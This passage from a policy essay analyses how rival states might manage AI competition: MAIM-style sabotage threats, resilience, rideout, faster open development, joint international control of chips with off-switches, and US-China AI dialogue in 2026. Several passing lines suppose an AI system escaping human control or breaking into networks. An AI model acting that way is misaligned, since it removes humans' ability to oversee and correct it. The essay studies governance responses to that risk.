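Waiting for clear evidence of danger is therefore risky, because the evidence may be a model that governments can no longer contain. Acting early is also risky, because states that expect a ban may stockpile chips or hide them in military datacentres. Announcing a future limit could thus set off the spread it was meant to prevent. Barnett recommends starting with steps that do not restrict development, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report new capabilities.

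The greatest threat to a ceiling is a model that can do AI research by itself. Once such a model existed, governments could no longer slow progress by watching a few thousand researchers, and the model could look for better algorithms without a large training run. A ceiling that relies on limiting human researchers would have to be in place before developers fully automate their research.

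## Could rivals coexist without relying on threats of sabotage?

States might be able to coexist with rival AI powers without threatening to sabotage their projects. Mazarr wants governments to promise not to attack each other's AI development and to prepare their societies for AI's dangers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on how a state could survive losing the AI race. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, argues for fast, open development. Supporters of joint control would give most of the world's advanced chips to an international organisation.

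| Plan | What would hold states to it | Which condition it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint and resilience | Public promises, and fear of retaliation for an attack | Resolve, since nobody has to carry out sabotage, and costs, since a rival's success does less harm |
| Rideout | Self-interest, since each state can adopt it alone | Costs, since losing the race does less harm |
| Fast, open development | A shared interest in avoiding miscalculation | Concealment |
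| Joint control of compute | Control over chips, backed by off-switches and force | The number of powers, and concealment |

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. If he is right, no state would suddenly gain the power to dominate the rest, so none would need to attack a rival to prevent that. He worries more about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm without being told to, and bombing a rival's datacentres would prevent few of these.

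His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as biological terrorism.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI projects in China and elsewhere, so that it can spot dangers early and identify attackers.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
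4. It disperses, hides and hardens its AI facilities, and prepares the whole country to cope with attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

Resilience makes an attack less attractive by reducing both the possible loss a state faces and the share of that loss an attack would prevent. In the earlier example, a state that could prevent half of a loss of 60 by attacking would accept up to a 15 percent risk of war. If it prepared well enough to halve the possible loss, and its rival dispersed its chips so that an attack would prevent only a fifth of what remained, the state should accept no more than a 3 percent risk.

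But hiding datacentres makes it harder for each side to learn what the other is doing. In the earlier game of secret projects, suppose that better preparation cut State B's loss from a finished project from 60 to 30, and that State A hid its work completely. B would still attack three-quarters of the time, and A would start a project two-thirds of the time instead of a third. Partial resilience combined with secrecy could therefore increase the number of dangerous projects without reducing the number of attacks. Governments would do better to strengthen their power grids, hospitals and networks before hiding their datacentres.

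The plan also depends heavily on the forecast that competition will be gradual. Mazarr accepts that everything could change if crossing a single threshold forced one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. Fully automated AI research might be such a threshold. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, and think the use of AI matters as much as its capability. But by November 2026, *Qiushi* was warning of an intelligence explosion, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. If leaders stop believing in gradual change, a promise not to attack will be as hard to trust as the leading power's promise not to exploit its lead.

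### Making defeat survivable

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving a first strike with enough weapons left to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI. They think much of the danger comes from the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve, without aiming to win the race to AGI or slow it.

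Karl Mueller had earlier sorted the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and rewards such as shared technology. Protection works even when the victim cannot identify the attacker, and it needs no treaty, inspectors or trust.

The strategy could make racing less tempting if both sides adopted it. Suppose again that dominance is worth 100, the balance 40 and being dominated 0, and that a sabotaged racer loses 20 in addition to its project. If a state thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of dominating, holding back is worth 20, and the threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage would succeed more than 80 percent of the time. If both states could withstand defeat, so that losing was worth 30 and winning only 70, holding back would be worth 35 and the threshold would fall to 64 percent. But without any threat of sabotage, the state would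 still gain by racing, because winning would be worth 70 and holding back only 35.

Some protective measures could alarm a rival. A missile shield, for example, would revive the fears behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Backup power stations, spare chips and hidden submarines are less threatening, because they help a state survive without removing its rival's ability to retaliate.

Rideout's greatest weakness is that it does not slow the race. A country might survive a rival government with better AI, because that government still has cities to protect and can be deterred. An AI system that had escaped human control might have nothing comparable to lose. Stronger networks and hospitals would limit some of the harm, but planners would be preparing for an opponent whose abilities nobody had measured.

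### Would faster development be safer?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a state that arms itself for defence can frighten a neighbour that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. The neighbour arms too, and both end up less secure. Kreps points to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

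Kreps therefore wants to shorten this period. Developers would move quickly but publish enough test results and information about their computing power for rivals to follow their progress. AGI could then help prevent wars by showing leaders how an opponent might interpret a blockade or how sanctions might affect their own economy. Each government could run its own simulations, using common assumptions and formats, and compare the results with others, since she does not expect them to share one system.

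Whether speed makes a state safer depends on the yearly risk of war and the risk that haste adds. Suppose each year of uncertainty brings a 2 percent chance of war. The chance of at least one war is then 33 percent over twenty years but only 10 percent over five. Finishing in five years is therefore safer unless haste adds more than about a 26 percent chance of disaster. If the yearly chance of war is 1 percent, that limit falls to 14 percent, slightly below the 15 percent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to a state that races and wins.

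Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AI companies automate most of their research before 2030, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying will save little time.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that haste itself is the problem. By 2025, companies that had once held back new models for months were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. A government that told its developers to hurry would probably increase the pressure to cut testing and safeguards.

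Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, and suggests that rivals proceed in small steps that each can check. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals can race more recklessly when they learn that the gap between them is narrow. Uncertainty might also persist after AGI arrives, since its owner could use it to develop a more powerful system in private.

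### Joint control of compute

Instead of watching each other's chips, states could manage them together. One such design, multi-sovereign deterrence, extends MAIM and would work as follows:

1. Members move most of their frontier chips to a few monitored sites run by an international organisation. Outside these sites, nobody may do AI research above a set amount of compute. The limit falls as algorithms improve.
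2. The organisation develops AI there, and members use the resulting models for approved purposes. Quotas for compute take account of each country's population and needs.
3. If a member breaks the rules, the organisation cuts off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute.
4. Members can also switch off the chips themselves if enough of them vote to do so. The suggested threshold is about 30 percent.
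5. If everything else fails, a state can attack a site with missiles. The organisation builds its sites far from cities to limit the casualties.

The low voting threshold makes it hard for a few governments to protect a dangerous project. The table assumes that ten members vote independently, each with a 50 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of voting to stop a harmless one.

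| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | Less than 0.1% |

In this example, requiring three votes to shut down a project works much better than requiring one or six. In practice, allies might vote together, so a great power with two loyal partners could shut down a harmless project for its own reasons.

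A pause under this system would cover every member at once, whereas a company that pauses alone soon falls behind. Joint control also leaves fewer sites to inspect and fewer developers that could lose control of an AI.

The model for the organisation is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed two industries essential for war under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, and its institutions were working by August 1952. But West Germany, unlike the United States or China today, was a defeated country that hoped to regain its sovereignty, and the United States encouraged the plan from outside.

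The leading state would have to give up the most. A quota based on population alone would cut the American share of the world's AI computing power from about 75 percent to about 4 percent. American leaders would need to be very afraid of the race to accept anything close to that.

Joint control could also fail suddenly. A government could send troops to seize a site on its own territory and try to disable the off-switches. Other members would then have to decide whether to use missiles, the same decision that makes MAIM so dangerous. If nobody dared to act, the host would hold a large share of the world's chips. Even without a seizure, an organisation that controlled most of the frontier would be close to a singleton, so its members would need reliable ways to restrain it.

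Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a looser arrangement in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A cartel of leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. Vaynman and Volpe think conventional arms control suits AI badly because the same system can serve civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. The arrangement could help a state judge what an opponent's weapons can do, but it would not reveal an intelligence recursion inside a civilian company.

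### Do these plans replace deterrence?

Most of these proposals change what states try to deter. Under MAIM, a state threatens a rival that develops dangerous AI. Under Mazarr's plan, it threatens a rival that attacks, and he wants the United States to keep many ways of retaliating. Rideout deters attacks by making them less likely to succeed. Threats to retaliate are easier to believe than MAIM's threats, since a state usually has more reason to respond to an attack than to start a conflict over a research project. But neither approach stops anyone from developing superintelligence. Joint control does limit development, but the design above ultimately relies on the same missile strikes as MAIM.

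Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage supports enforceable agreements because it gives states a reason to accept inspections. Mazarr sees a greater risk that it will encourage secrecy and an arms race, and his proposed promise not to attack would rule out such threats.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose the leading state expects 60 from continuing to compete. An agreement is worth 70 if its rival complies and 0 if the rival cheats. If the leader is 80 percent confident that its rival will comply, the agreement is worth 56 and the leader refuses. If threats of sabotage cut the value of competing to 45, it signs. But if the threats also reduce its confidence to 60 percent, the agreement is worth only 42 and the leader refuses again. Threats help in this example only if confidence stays above about 64 percent.

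Iran's history offers some support for each view. Stuxnet and economic sanctions did not prevent the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections, and the sanctions may have made Iran more willing to sign. In June 2025, Israel started bombing two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The meeting never took place, and Iran later stopped cooperating with inspectors. Pressure short of open attack seems to leave more room for negotiation, but two episodes in one country are not enough to establish this.

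A threat is also more useful in negotiations if the state making it can visibly give it up. In 1983 NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. Four years later the two superpowers agreed to destroy their missiles of this class and let inspectors watch. A state cannot visibly give up secret access to a rival's datacentre, because the rival could not confirm that it had kept no other way in.

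An agreement still needs a way to respond to cheating. States could resume their own research, cut off chip supplies or, in the worst case, sabotage the forbidden project. A threat to punish a state for breaking an agreed rule is less likely to damage negotiations than a threat made before any rule exists. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore more persuasive about enforcing an agreement than about using sabotage to obtain one.

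### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan.

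Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of talks in November and set up a communication channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and urge the two governments to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

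Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. They have no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power.

Trump showed little interest in going further than this. On September 29, days after Xi left, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In November Bessent gave the dialogue a more practical purpose, which was to share methods for testing AI and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

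Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum" guardrails for AI, but Trump said they had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said their understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions covered all major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. An officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in a few minutes is involved, but may have little real control.

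The understanding about military decisions could still reduce the risk of accidental war. But neither side would learn from it whether the other had automated its AI research, which is the most important information for a stable balance.

### What a hotline can and cannot do

The incident channel would be most useful when a government has evidence to offer. In the earlier example, only 30 percent of alarms about secret projects were real. Suppose an innocent government can provide convincing evidence 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one can fake it 10 percent of the time. The chance that the suspect has a secret project then falls from 30 to 5 percent if it provides the evidence, and rises to 66 percent if it doesn't.

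Officials must also be willing to answer when the other side calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings about testing might make officials more willing to answer, because they would know the people calling. The meetings would also let each side explain in advance what it considers a serious incident. An AI system that breaks into a foreign company's server by mistake might deserve a routine notice, while one that enters a military network would call for an immediate warning.

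### What would China accept?

Chinese officials have been more willing than Trump to discuss limits on AI, at least in general terms. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Lonergan quotes the Chinese record of the meeting, which says the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". She also cites a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance.

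These statements suggest that Beijing would accept talks, warnings about incidents, cooperation against terrorists and human control over nuclear weapons. They include no offer to allow inspections of Chinese datacentres or to cap AI capability. Shen Yi's proposals for preventing crises could also leave algorithms secret. Some Chinese researchers have gone further and worked with Western colleagues on ways to verify limits on frontier AI, but their work does not commit the government.

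Inspections would also be sensitive because Beijing, according to Lonergan, sees AI as a matter of the Communist Party's security as well as the country's. Foreign inspectors who examined how a Chinese datacentre used its chips might also learn how the party monitors citizens. Confidential AI inspectors could ease this concern if they prove reliable.

Mistrust adds to the problem. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the obstacle. The United States announced its latest chip controls only three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

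The obvious bargain would be for Washington to offer China more chips in return for inspections. Bessent has ruled out selling anything better than Nvidia's H200 for now, and says Chinese companies have ordered few of those because they are trying to build their own supply. He thinks those companies are many years behind, but if they succeed, Beijing will have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for American chips.
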